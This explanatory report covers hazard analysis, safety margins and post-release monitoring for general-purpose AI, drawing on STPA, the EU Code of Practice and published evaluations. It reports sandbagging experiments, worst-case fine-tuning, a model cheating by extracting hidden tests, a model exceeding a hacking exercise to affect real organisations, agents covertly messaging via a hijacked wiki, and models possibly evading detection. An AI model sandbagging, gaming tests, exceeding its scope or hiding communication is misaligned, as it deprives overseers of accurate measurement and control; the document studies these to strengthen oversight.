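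Leveson gives several reasons to distrust probability estimates. These estimates tend to leave out causes that are hard to quantify, such as management decisions and software flaws. New technology has no accident record from which to calculate a rate. Different teams estimating the frequency of the same event in the same system have reached widely different answers. People also tend to judge an event improbable if they can't easily think of how it could happen. Analysts commonly assign a probability before studying the possible causes, then drop the hazards that look unlikely.

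Batteries in the Boeing 787 are one of her examples. US accident investigators at the NTSB reported in *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014) that Boeing had estimated a battery cell would overheat and vent about once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries did so within nine days in January 2013, when the fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours. Two events in that many hours is nearly 400 times the rate Boeing had estimated. A third battery vented a year later. In its *Aircraft Serious Incident Investigation Report* (2014), the Japan Transport Safety Board counts three events in under 250,000 hours, which is still at least 120 times the estimate.

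The number rested on assumptions that nobody had tested properly. AINonline's *NTSB Cites Deficient Safety Assessment by Boeing in 787 Fire* (2014) reports that Boeing expected a short circuit inside a cell to affect only that cell and not to start a fire. Boeing gave no engineering justification and did not consider the consequences of being wrong. In the Boston incident, all eight cells of the battery overheated one after another. The Japan Transport Safety Board adds that basing the failure rate on the records of similar batteries was probably inappropriate. During development, engineers short-circuited a cell by driving a nail through it, and the overheating did not spread, but they had left out the wire that grounds the battery in the aircraft. When investigators repeated the test with the wire, the battery overheated uncontrollably. AI testers run the same risk when they test a model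 without its scaffold.

The case does not show that engineers should never estimate probabilities. Leveson draws her examples from systems that had accidents, which leaves out estimates that proved right. Boeing's figure was also precise enough for two events to refute it, but no number of events could refute the statement that a fire is "possible". Plausibility alone is little help in setting priorities, because almost any assumption about what a general-purpose model can't do could plausibly fail. Leveson therefore ranks indicators by the severity of the hazards behind them. She accepts that plausibility stands in for likelihood, but thinks choosing between two categories is less error-prone than giving a figure such as 3.5 in 10 million.

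The most useful part of her argument for a hazard list is that analysts may estimate a hazard's probability to decide where to work first, but should not remove an entry because the estimate is low.

### Signals, responses and owners

Each vulnerable assumption then needs an indicator that would show it failing. For every indicator, Leveson asks engineers to record the assumption, how and when they will check it, and what they will do if it no longer holds. Thomas and Malmquist give an example from aircraft maintenance in *A Systems Engineering Approach to Safety Performance Indicators and Accident Causality*. The assumption is that technicians override a warning only when the parts catalogue has changed. The indicator compares overrides with catalogue updates, so an override without an update shows that the assumption has failed.

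Leveson calls actions that keep an assumption true *shaping actions* and actions that prepare for its failure *hedging actions*. For example, a developer might prevent customers from fine-tuning a model so that they cannot train it to attack computers, which is a shaping action. As a hedging action, it might build a switch that cuts off the model's internet access in case the model learns to attack them anyway. *Signposts* are foreseeable events, such as the release of a new scaffold, after which someone must check an assumption again. Because not every change is foreseeable, people also have to check assumptions while the system is in use.

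Engineers should decide how to respond to a warning sign before it appears, because people tend to explain away unwelcome signals. At the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, the staff switched off the refrigeration unit that kept a toxic chemical cool, and someone raised the temperature alarm's threshold to match. The alarm could no longer give early warning of the 1984 leak. A developer could make the same mistake by raising its limit for a dangerous capability as soon as a model exceeds it. Leveson suggests that an independent group may need to do the monitoring and order the response, rather than managers who are also under pressure to deliver the product.

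The 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, illustrates the need for an owner. The designers of TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, had assumed that airlines would train pilots to follow it even when an air traffic controller told them otherwise. One of the airlines involved had not been doing so for a long time. Apparently, either nobody was responsible for checking or the person responsible did not check.

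There is little evidence that the whole method prevents accidents. Leveson reports that documenting the assumptions behind TCAS did not take unreasonable effort, but calls this anecdotal. In a trial she describes at a drinking-water plant, a related method produced 43 warning signs. The staff had been using only 6 of these, and adopted 14 into the plant's safety system. This suggests that the method finds signs people consider useful, but it doesn't show that the plant became safer.

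El Badaoui, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing a Novel Systems Thinking approach inspired by STPA*, object that Leveson does not give a measurement for every assumption or a way of monitoring them continuously. They add a threshold and a named supervisor for each indicator. In their study of British roads, one assumption is that ambulances take badly injured people directly to a major trauma centre in time. The indicator is the time patients spend being moved between hospitals, the supervisor is the trauma coordinator, and one response is to send an air ambulance. Some assumptions, they note, such as that staff are still competent, require an audit because no instrument can measure them. The study shows how to record these details in a table, but it did not test whether doing so improved safety.

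### The requirement in the EU Code

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) has a similar requirement for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. This chapter, the EU Code for short, is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. A developer that signs it must send the EU's AI Office a *Model Report* justifying why the model's risks are acceptable. Under Measure 7.2(2), the report must also state the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which this justification would no longer hold. If one of these conditions occurs, the developer must update the report.

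The EU Code has developers define risk tiers in terms of measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Developers will therefore typically justify a risk by saying that the model can't yet do something. This may stop being true after release, so it matters that entries say when they stop being valid.

Measure 7.2(2) requires less than Leveson's method, because the developer doesn't have to explain how it would detect each condition or what it would do next. Other measures require monitoring after release and clear responsibilities for managing risk, but they don't link these to individual conditions. So a developer could list "a major advance in elicitation" as a condition, and nobody could tell whether it had happened. "Any scaffold with which the model completes 10% of our intrusion exercises" would be much more useful. The public may never see the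 conditions, because the full report goes to the AI Office and developers have to publish at most a summary.

The EU Code also differs from Leveson in requiring an estimate of the probability of harm, though a word such as "unlikely" is enough. She criticises such categories as poorly defined. A developer can satisfy both the Code and Leveson by giving the estimate and recording the assumptions it expects to hold.

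### A complete entry

The entry below and its figures are invented. A company sells a coding agent, a model in a scaffold that lets it write programs, run them and use the internet. The company runs the model on its own servers.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Losses | Theft of data, and damage to other people's computers |
| Hazard | The agent acts on computers over which its user has no authority. |
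| Constraint | The agent must act only on computers over which its user has authority. If it acts on any other, the company must detect this and stop it. |
| Safeguards at release | The company has trained the model to refuse requests to break into computers. A monitoring program reviews one session in 20. The agent can reach any internet address. |
| Assumption | With the best known scaffold, the agent completes under 10% of a set of 100 multi-step intrusion exercises. At release it completed 4%. |
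| How it could fail | A better scaffold, a higher token limit, new tools, fine-tuning, or several copies working together |
| Indicator | The share of these exercises that the agent completes in at least one of ten attempts, at the highest token limit on sale (50 million at release). At 10% or more, the assumption has failed. |
| When to check | Every three months, and whenever the testers learn of a scaffold that may be better than their current one |
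| Response | Within a day, limit the agent to approved internet addresses and have the monitoring program review every session. Keep both measures until the company has redone the analysis. |
| Owner | The head of safety, who does not report to the product team and can order the response alone |

The company accepted such light safeguards because of this assumption. It reasoned that if a user got past the refusals, or the agent misbehaved on its own, the intrusion would almost always fail, so reviewing one session in 20 seemed enough. If a tester later measures 12%, the entry shows which decision this undermines and who must act.

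The details of the test prevent some easy mistakes. If the entry did not specify the best known scaffold, testers could repeat the test every three months with an outdated one and always get 4%. If it left out the number of attempts, two testers could get different scores from the same agent. Using the same exercises each time makes the results comparable.

The entry still has weaknesses. The exercises are only a sample of possible intrusions, and 4 successes out of 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 10%. The 10% limit is also a judgement, since an agent does not suddenly become dangerous between 9% and 11%. Practice systems may be easier or harder to break into than real ones.

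More basically, the assumption covers only part of the hazard. An agent can crash someone's server during an intrusion it never completes. It can also use a password it finds in a file to log in to a computer it should not touch, which takes hardly any skill. The company should record these as separate scenarios, because a low score on the exercises is not evidence about either one.

### Whether well-written hazards go out of date

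Someone trained in STPA might object that a properly written hazard never stops being valid. Losses come from what people value, such as their lives and property, and that does not change when a model improves. The hazard does not change either, because its wording names no cause. The agent in the example must not act on other people's computers, whether it completes 4% of the exercises or 90%. Leveson writes that "hazards rarely change". On this view, a list goes out of date only if someone has mistaken causes for hazards.

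This objection is largely right, and it makes maintenance easier. A new scaffold would change none of the first three rows of the invented entry. The company would have to revisit only the assumption and the safeguards that depend on it, rather than rewrite its whole list whenever someone publishes a better technique. The objection also explains why "The agent discovers an unknown flaw in a web server" is a poor hazard, because it describes one way of reaching the dangerous state and the agent may find another.

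But a new capability can lead to a loss that nobody listed. In Leveson and Thomas's method, stakeholders decide at the start which losses to prevent, and analysts may deliberately exclude some. The office assistant's analysts, for example, listed only the leak of the firm's secrets. Suppose the assistant becomes good enough at answering medical questions that employees start asking it about their symptoms. Bad advice could now injure someone, but no hazard on the list leads to that loss. Employees already valued their health when the list was written, but the analysts had no reason to connect it with this system.

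The people affected can change as well. If the coding agent became very good at finding possible flaws in free software, its users might send thousands of reports to the volunteers who maintain it. The volunteers could no longer find the serious reports among the trivial ones, so dangerous flaws would remain open. This could happen without the agent accessing any computer without authority, and its users might be satisfied. The volunteers were not involved when the company wrote the list, so nobody asked them which losses they wanted to prevent.

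Wording can also be too abstract to use. "The system must not harm people" will never go out of date, but no engineer can build or test anything from it. Leveson and Thomas therefore refine general hazards into specific ones. One of the constraints they derive from "Aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground" is that the aircraft must slow down at a certain rate within a certain number of seconds after landing. The right numbers depend on the aircraft and the runway, so they can become wrong. For the coding agent, someone has to decide what counts as authority over a rented server, or over a computer that belongs to a customer's client. If the top of the list is kept abstract, most of the entries that can go out of date will therefore be at the more detailed levels, where engineers do their work.

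In the same remark about hazards, Leveson adds that changes to a system may introduce new ones. With general-purpose AI, customers make many of these changes. If they connect several agents into a team, the word "system" in a hazard entry no longer refers to the system the developer analysed.

### Inability and permission

A developer may believe that a constraint will hold because the model is unable to violate it, as in the invented entry. Such a constraint is *capability-dependent*. A constraint is *capability-independent* if something outside the model prevents the violation, however capable the model is. For example, the company could run the agent on an isolated machine that can reach only addresses the customer has proved it controls. This limit would work the same way at 4% and at 60%. It would also stop the agent from using a password it had found for someone else's server, a case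 the intrusion exercises do not cover.

If the company relies on the agent's inability to cause the harm, the customer keeps all the agent's functions, but the company has to pay for testing. One full check in the example runs 100 exercises ten times each and uses up to 50 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, quarterly checks cost up to $50,000 each, or $200,000 a year, before the company pays anyone to look for better scaffolds. The assumption that the agent is unable may also become false the day after a check, and the company might not find out for three months.

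Limits on permissions need less testing but make the product less useful. The agent can no longer download a program library or read documentation from an unlisted site. Customers must keep their address lists current, and some will avoid interruptions by approving far more addresses than they need. This would defeat the limit even if the model hadn't changed. TCAS had a comparable problem. Its designers let pilots switch off its instructions to climb or descend so that these wouldn't distract them during take-off and landing. Leveson explains that this created a new danger, and that the designers had to assume pilots would use the switch only at the right times.

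How well permissions work also depends partly on capability, because the isolated machine relies on software, and a sufficiently capable agent might find a flaw in it. The company is therefore assuming that the agent can't break out, and it should record and test that assumption like any other. Removing the network connection would be safer but would also remove much of the reason for buying the agent.

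Training a model to refuse requests does not remove its ability to fulfill them, and the refusals last only until users find a wording that works or fine-tune them away. The EU Code lists refusal training among its examples of safeguards, alongside limiting access to vetted users and not publishing the weights at first. The Code requires safeguards to withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them.

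A developer can limit a model's permissions only while it runs the model itself. With open weights, anyone who runs a copy sets that copy's permissions, so the developer can rely only on what the model is unable to do.

Leveson and Thomas give the highest priority to enforcing assumptions through system design, which favours relying on permissions where the developer controls them and the possible loss is severe. If strict limits would make the product useless, a developer with a fallback may still rely on the model's inability. In the invented entry, the fallback is to limit the agent to approved addresses within a day, which the company can do only if it has built and tested the restriction before release.

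## Allowing a margin for later gains

In the invented entry, the coding agent completed 4% of its intrusion exercises at release, and the company considered its safeguards adequate up to 10%. The gap of six percentage points between the measured result and that limit is the *safety margin*. The entry includes no justification for a margin of that size. To justify it, the company would have to estimate how much more people could get out of the agent before the next check.

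### Lower and upper bounds

Barring luck or cheating, a test score is only a lower bound on a model's capability, because better elicitation might have raised the score.

A safety claim needs an *upper bound*. If the company writes that the agent can't complete 10% of the exercises with any scaffold, it is also making a claim about scaffolds that nobody has written yet. Let *s* be the score, *T* the threshold and *m* the most that better methods could add. The claim is true if

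*s* + *m* < *T*

Testers can measure *s*, and the developer chooses *T*, but someone has to estimate *m*.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, guidance from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and the Chinese developer Z.AI. They write that ordinary tests give only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, and that testers get a tighter upper bound by modifying the model as an attacker would. Strictly speaking, this is still a lower bound, because testers cannot try every modification. Treating it as an upper bound assumes that nobody outside the developer will find a modification that produces worse behaviour. This is plausible on the day of release if the developer has more skill, data and compute than any likely attacker, but it becomes less plausible as new techniques appear.

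### Experiments with hidden capabilities

The most direct way to reduce *m* is to put more effort into elicitation before release. The EU Code requires developers to be at least as good at elicitation as the people likely to misuse the model, and to test it with scaffolds and tools like those its customers will use. A developer normally can't tell whether it has done enough, because nobody knows the model's true capability. Researchers have avoided this problem by hiding a known capability in a model and checking whether evaluators can find it.

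In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), researchers trained models to do badly on certain tasks unless the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover the skill without the password. Fine-tuning on a few good answers was often enough, even when the answers covered only part of the subject. When no such answers were available, *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes its own attempts and training rewards the successful ones, also often worked, though somewhat less reliably.

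In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), evaluators faced a harder problem because they didn't know which models were concealing ability. A red team prepared five models. Two of them *sandbagged*, meaning they concealed part of their ability, in this case by imitating a weaker model unless they were given a password. The other three were harmless, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to attract suspicion. A blue team of three or four people had to identify the sandbaggers.

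In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three harmless models. Trying different prompts mostly misled the team, because even unrelated prompts sometimes raised harmless models' scores as much as sandbaggers' scores. One of the accused models was a small public model that the red team had padded to look larger, and the blue team found its ordinary mistakes suspicious.

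In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. It trained each model repeatedly on a single correct solution to a task. This raised one sandbagger's scores above those it achieved with the password. The other sandbagger hid its ability only on hacking exercises, and the blue team ran out of time before it could set up training for tasks that use tools. Taylor and colleagues later found that one demonstration would have raised that model's score by 35 percentage points. The blue team ultimately classified two of the five models correctly, partly because the training had also improved a harmless model.

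The second phase is more encouraging for a developer setting a margin than this result suggests. The blue team had to decide whether a model was hiding something, so an improvement in a harmless model could cause a false alarm. The developer only needs to know how high the score can go. If one demonstration adds 10 points to a harmless model's score, the margin should allow for those 10 points, because a user who can fine-tune the model could gain them too.

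However, the demonstration generally had to come from the task on which the model was underperforming. Training on other tasks could expose the model that sandbagged broadly, but not the one that sandbagged only on hacking. Evaluators can therefore miss a hidden ability they never thought to test for. The blue team also took its demonstrations from a stronger model, but the developer of the strongest model would have to pay people to write them.

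Taylor and colleagues caution that a password lock may be easier to break than underperformance that arises in other ways, and both of their sandbagging models came from the same original model. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models that resisted elicitation by reinforcement learning on biosecurity and AI research tasks. A developer that relies on reinforcement learning alone to elicit capabilities may therefore set its margin too low.

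### Worst-case fine-tuning by the developer

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can try to do what an attacker might do with them afterwards. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, the two open-weight models it released in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then acted as that attacker, training the larger model with OpenAI's best internal reinforcement learning methods.

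The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests until it refused almost none. Its score on a general science test did not fall. For biology, they trained it to research questions with a web browser and to find errors that another model had planted in laboratory protocols. For hacking, they used 264 practice exercises in finding hidden text. The model could search the web, but they blocked sites that contained solutions.

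Wallace and colleagues compared the results with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below "High" capability. In OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches High in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

The biology training substantially improved the model's scores on many tests, partly because the model had stopped refusing. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On other tests, run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average.

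The hacking training achieved little. The score on professional-level exercises rose slightly, by no more than chance could explain, and stayed below o3's. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early, and the model had already been trained extensively in the skills needed to avoid them.

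OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI was judging its own product, but it published enough detail for others to examine the reasoning.

The evidence is stronger for hacking than for biology. A model that can't complete a simulated attack without hints seems a long way from automating real ones. In biology, OpenAI was already treating a newer model, ChatGPT Agent, as High, so a model about as good as o3 may have been fairly close to the threshold. The comparison with o3 shows which model scored higher but not how far either was from High.

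Wallace and colleagues also list ways a real attacker might do better than they did. Their training sets were small, and the hacking set contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. Their scaffolds were simple, although other researchers had achieved better results by dividing work among several agents. They also did not restore the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

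Another reason OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss was that some existing open-weight model already scored at or near its level on most biology tests, so the release would add little danger. Wallace and colleagues point out a weakness in this argument. If each new open model is only slightly better than the last, a series of releases can cross a threshold even though no single release seems to matter much.

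Tse and colleagues have since recommended worst-case fine-tuning as a necessary step before any developer releases a frontier model's weights. They offer this as guidance and report no new experiment of this kind. They also argue that open-weight models need a wider margin than models a developer runs itself. Most users can't remove a model's safeguards, but a professional team can do so and publish the result for anyone to download. The developer therefore has to plan for the most capable people who might modify the model, even if they are few. Tse and colleagues give no figure for the extra margin, but recommend an overall judgement that also considers how well society could withstand the harm. They cite evidence that the gap in dangerous capabilities between a model with its safeguards and one without them grows with the model's size, so a developer shouldn't simply reuse a margin it worked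 out for a smaller model.

A developer can also try to widen the margin by making the model worse at dangerous tasks. The Chinese company Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, but the model's predecessor had scored only 33%. OpenAI had roughly halved several of the biology datasets used for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had similar general ability and no such reduction, and found no clear effect of the reduction on biology scores.

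### A buffer in effective compute

Anthropic's first safety framework, published in 2023, set the margin at a factor of six in *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in training methods. The tests were meant to give warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. In principle, this unit also covers techniques applied after training, because researchers such as Davidson and colleagues have estimated how much extra training compute would produce the same gains.

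If the buffer is *B* and people apply techniques with gains *g*₁, *g*₂ and so on, what remains is

*B* / (*g*₁ × *g*₂ × …)

Suppose a model is 6x away from the threshold and someone publishes a scaffold that gives a 5x gain. The remaining buffer is 6/5, or 1.2x. A second technique that gives a 2x gain brings the total to 10x, which puts the model past the threshold by a factor of about 1.7.

This calculation assumes that gains multiply, so that the second technique is still worth 2x when combined with the first. In practice the two may overlap, and if the second added nothing to the first, 1.2x would remain. The gpt-oss study suggests that gains can be small once a model has had a lot of training. Wallace and colleagues tried fine-tuning the model on another model's successful solutions, letting it choose the best of several next steps, and giving it more attempts. None of these added more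 than four percentage points to its hacking scores. The researchers estimated that solving 75% of the professional exercises would take about 367 attempts at each. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

Gains can also reinforce one another. A higher token limit does little for a model that loses track of its earlier work, but it may help a great deal once a scaffold lets the model keep notes. Multiplying the separate gains would then underestimate the total. In the example, the second technique needs to add only slightly more than a 1.2x gain on top of the first to pass the threshold, so it might do so even if the two gains overlap heavily.

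The buffer is useful only if the developer can tell how far away the threshold is. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed the first year of its framework and reported several shortcomings (Anthropic, 2026). Some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting or choosing the best of several answers. In one field, the company had not designed its tests to establish the promised 6x buffer. It could not make such predictions confidently with its techniques, so it had relied on observations and rough estimates.

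Anthropic considered the danger minimal because it believed that substantial under-elicitation was unlikely and that capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale. In a comment on the LessWrong post *anthropic rewrote its rsp*, a member of its Alignment Stress-Testing team acknowledged "significant under-elicitation" but argued that the thresholds were so far away that the models would probably not have crossed them even with better elicitation.

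This is a reasonable defence if separate evidence shows that the distance is large. For example, if a model fails at the first step of every task and experts can see that it doesn't understand the problem, a better prompt is unlikely to make it dangerous. But if the only evidence is the scores, the argument is circular, because poor elicitation lowers the scores and makes the distance look larger than it is. The defence also gets weaker as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for AI research ability, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but published a separate report on the risk of sabotage rather than rely on that judgement alone.

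### Forecasts

Evaluators can also allow a margin by forecasting the risks of later models. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5, it concluded that neither GPT-5 nor further incremental development of similar models was likely to pose certain severe risks, such as automating AI research. METR later checked whether OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was an incremental improvement of the kind it had allowed for.

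One of its measures was the *50% time horizon*. METR estimates how long each task in a set would take a skilled person, then finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time. The new model's horizon was 162 minutes (uncertainty range 75 to 350 minutes), in line with the trend. METR also found no changes relevant to these risks in the model's architecture, its training incentives or what it could access.

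This approach saves effort because a new model can rely on an earlier assessment if it meets the stated conditions. The forecast is also easy to check, unlike a buffer in compute. But a trend through successive models, like a scaling curve, does not cover what a single model gains after release. To forecast those gains, a developer would need a record of how earlier models improved after they were released.

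### What the EU Code requires of a margin

Measure 4.1 of the EU Code makes a safety margin compulsory for the developers that sign it. They must apply one to every systemic risk they identify when they decide whether it is acceptable. The margin must be appropriate to the risk, and it must take account of limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas:

- The sources of the risk may change. The Code's example is a model whose capabilities improve after the assessment.
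- The assessment may be wrong, for instance because the testers under-elicited the model or because similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past.
- The safeguards may fail if someone circumvents, disables or subverts them.

The Code thus covers errors in the measured score *s* and later increases in capability. It also covers safeguards, which affect the threshold *T*. In the invented entry, 10% is the right threshold only if monitoring one session in 20 works as well as the company believed. If users learn to evade the monitor, the right threshold may fall to 7%, which would halve the six-point margin even though the agent has not improved.

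Past accuracy could be the most useful guide to setting the margin. A developer can compare the scores it published when it released its older models with the best anyone has achieved with them since. If it measured 20% on a test and outsiders later reached 35% with the same model, it has evidence that a margin of less than 15 percentage points was too small for that model. Several such comparisons would be a better basis for the next margin than a guess, although newer models may gain more than older ones did.

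Measure 4.1 of the Code does not prescribe a number, unit or method of calculation for the margins. The developer must describe its margins in the Model Report, so the AI Office can question them. This flexibility makes sense because the field has no agreed method, but two developers could test equally capable models, choose very different margins and both claim to comply. Under Measure 4.2, a developer must also act before proceeding if it can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, even if the risk is acceptable today.

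### Harder measurements in 2026

All these methods start from a test score, and test scores have become harder to interpret. Tse and colleagues note that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model that recognises a test could hold back, which would make the score too low and the margin look larger than it is. It could also behave more carefully than usual, which would lead testers to overestimate how well its safeguards work. A model that exploits a loophole may pass without doing the task, so its score can be too high and is no longer a reliable lower bound.

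METR (2026) encountered this problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate answers containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

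| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. If a developer had set a threshold at 40 hours, the first row would suggest a comfortable margin, but the other two would mean the model had already passed the threshold. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, and a horizon beyond 270 hours is outside the range in which METR trusts its tests.

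The right row depends partly on the hazard. Someone who wants to know whether the model can do a month of software engineering should not count answers it got by cheating as successes. For an entry about breaking into computers, the cheating is relevant evidence, because finding and exploiting a weakness in the test environment is a form of hacking. METR believes that the wording of the instructions and the scaffold's prompts affect how often models cheat, so another laboratory might get a different result from the same tasks.

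METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. In place of the measurement, it relied on other test results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. The conclusion may well have been correct, but a trend is least informative about a model that departs from it, which is the case a margin is supposed to cover. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

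METR also observed that the model reasoned about its test environment and showed substantial awareness of its situation. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's misconduct, because this suggested that more dangerous tendencies would also be found. It said it might worry more if future models appeared to misbehave much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

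Testers also need time to deal with these problems. The EU Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. The blue team in the sandbagging study had 240 person-hours, less than two working weeks for a team of four, and missed a hidden hacking ability because it ran out of time. Fewer rounds of testing fit into the Code's 20 days than before, because models now benefit from much longer attempts. At an assumed speed of 100 tokens per second, one attempt at a hacking exercise with a limit of 50 million tokens takes almost six days. Testers can run many attempts at once, but they need the results before they can improve the scaffold and try again. They could complete only four rounds in four weeks, while users can keep improving their scaffolds for as long as the model is available.

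## Looking for hazards that are not on the list

A safety margin allows for growth in a known danger but gives no protection against a danger that nobody wrote down. After release, someone therefore also has to look for hazards missing from the list.

A monitoring program built from a hazard list finds only the hazards on that list. The invented coding agent's program, for example, looks for sessions in which the agent acts on computers its user has no authority over. If users had the agent flood software volunteers with trivial flaw reports, the program would pass all of these sessions, because none of them violates that constraint. It would still pass them if it reviewed every session instead of one in 20.

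Monitoring for listed hazards and searching for unlisted ones are separate jobs. For a listed hazard, engineers can write a definition, build a *classifier* (a program that sorts text into categories), count the cases and set an alarm. An open-ended search has no definition to start from, so people read samples, group conversations to see what users are doing, and ask outsiders what has gone wrong. Someone who knows the hazard list then has to decide whether anything unexpected they find belongs on it.

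The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives more attention to the listed risks. Measure 3.5 requires developers to monitor models after release, mainly to learn whether risks they have already identified are still acceptable. To find new risks, Measure 2.1 requires developers to consider monitoring results and near misses when they compile their list of possible risks, and Measure 3.2 requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. These measures cover only *systemic* risks, roughly those that could affect the EU market or society at large, so one false report to one police department would be unlikely to qualify.

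### What each source of information can reveal

Measure 3.5 gives eleven examples of monitoring methods. Developers must take them into account but don't have to use them all.

Usage logs, which record what users asked and what the model did, are the broadest source. They can show a new use within hours, but a single record is often ambiguous. For example, a request to scan a network for weaknesses may come from a criminal or from the person paid to protect it. In November 2025, CyberScoop reported how Anthropic had discovered a Chinese hacking operation that was using its models. Classifiers flagged suspicious activity, and because single records were ambiguous, investigators then had to read many prompts and answers together, with Claude's help. Logs also don't show whether anyone ran a program that the model wrote.

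User reports can fill some of that gap. The Code suggests feedback forms, anonymous channels and regular talks with the people affected. An employee who followed bad medical advice from an office assistant can report an injury that no log contains. But people report only what they notice and can trace to a model, and users who got what they wanted have no reason to complain. The volunteers in the coding example are not users, so they may not know where to report a problem.

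Bug bounties pay outsiders to find flaws, and they attract skilled people. However, the developer decides which flaws qualify, so bounties tend to reward finding hazards already on the list. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts to rate 27 safety measures against four areas of risk. Bug bounties ranked in the lower half in every area. Between 70% and 91% of the experts, depending on the area, agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would reduce risk. These are opinions rather than measurements, and fewer than 8% of the experts worked in industry.

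Developers can also watch public code, known malware, forums and social media. This is probably how they would first hear of a new scaffold or a fine-tuned copy of an open-weight model. Some misbehaviour by models also leaves public traces. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), a report of 4 September described a swarm of AI agents that had taken over a little-known German wiki and used it to exchange messages. OpenAI confirmed that its models were involved. People who modify a model for crime or profit are less likely to make their work public.

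Outside evaluators can see more than users. Measure 3.5 requires developers to give an adequate number of them free access to the most capable version on the market, to its written reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Models that count as similarly safe to an accepted reference model are exempt. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. Removing the safeguards lets evaluators observe behaviour that refusals would otherwise hide. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes such a test, in which the UK AI Security Institute gave the model Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

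But evaluators bring their own lists, and they need time and access. The head of one evaluation company said in Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* that outsiders used to have about five weeks with a model before release and now sometimes have five days. Infosecurity Magazine cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute before release. Measure 3.5 would not have prevented this, since it concerns access to models already on the market. When testing before release gets shorter, more hazards have to be found afterwards.

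Measure 3.1 of the Code lists incident databases as a source of model-independent information. They are useful because they include other companies' failures, which a developer's own logs can't show. The AI Incident Database covers cases as different as a consultancy's report with invented references and an OpenAI agent's entry into an Australian government portal. It lists the portal incident under the date it happened, 18 June 2026, but OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September, so a developer who searched the database in July would not have found it.

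### Grouping millions of conversations

Nobody can read millions of conversations, and classifiers need a definition of what to detect. Clustering avoids both problems by grouping similar conversations without predefined categories. Anthropic's Clio system does this in several steps (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024).

A small model first reads each conversation and summarizes it in a sentence or two by answering a question, such as what the user wanted. It is instructed to leave out names and other private details. A second program, an *embedding model*, then turns each summary into a list of several hundred numbers, which serve as the coordinates of a point. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, so their points lie close together.

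An algorithm named *k-means* then divides the points into *k* groups. It starts with *k* provisional centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the assignments settle. The aim is to make this sum as small as possible:

Σ ‖*x*ᵢ − *μ*₍ᵢ₎‖²

Here *x*ᵢ is the position of summary *i*, and *μ*₍ᵢ₎ is the centre of its group. The analysts choose *k*, which determines how fine the groups are.

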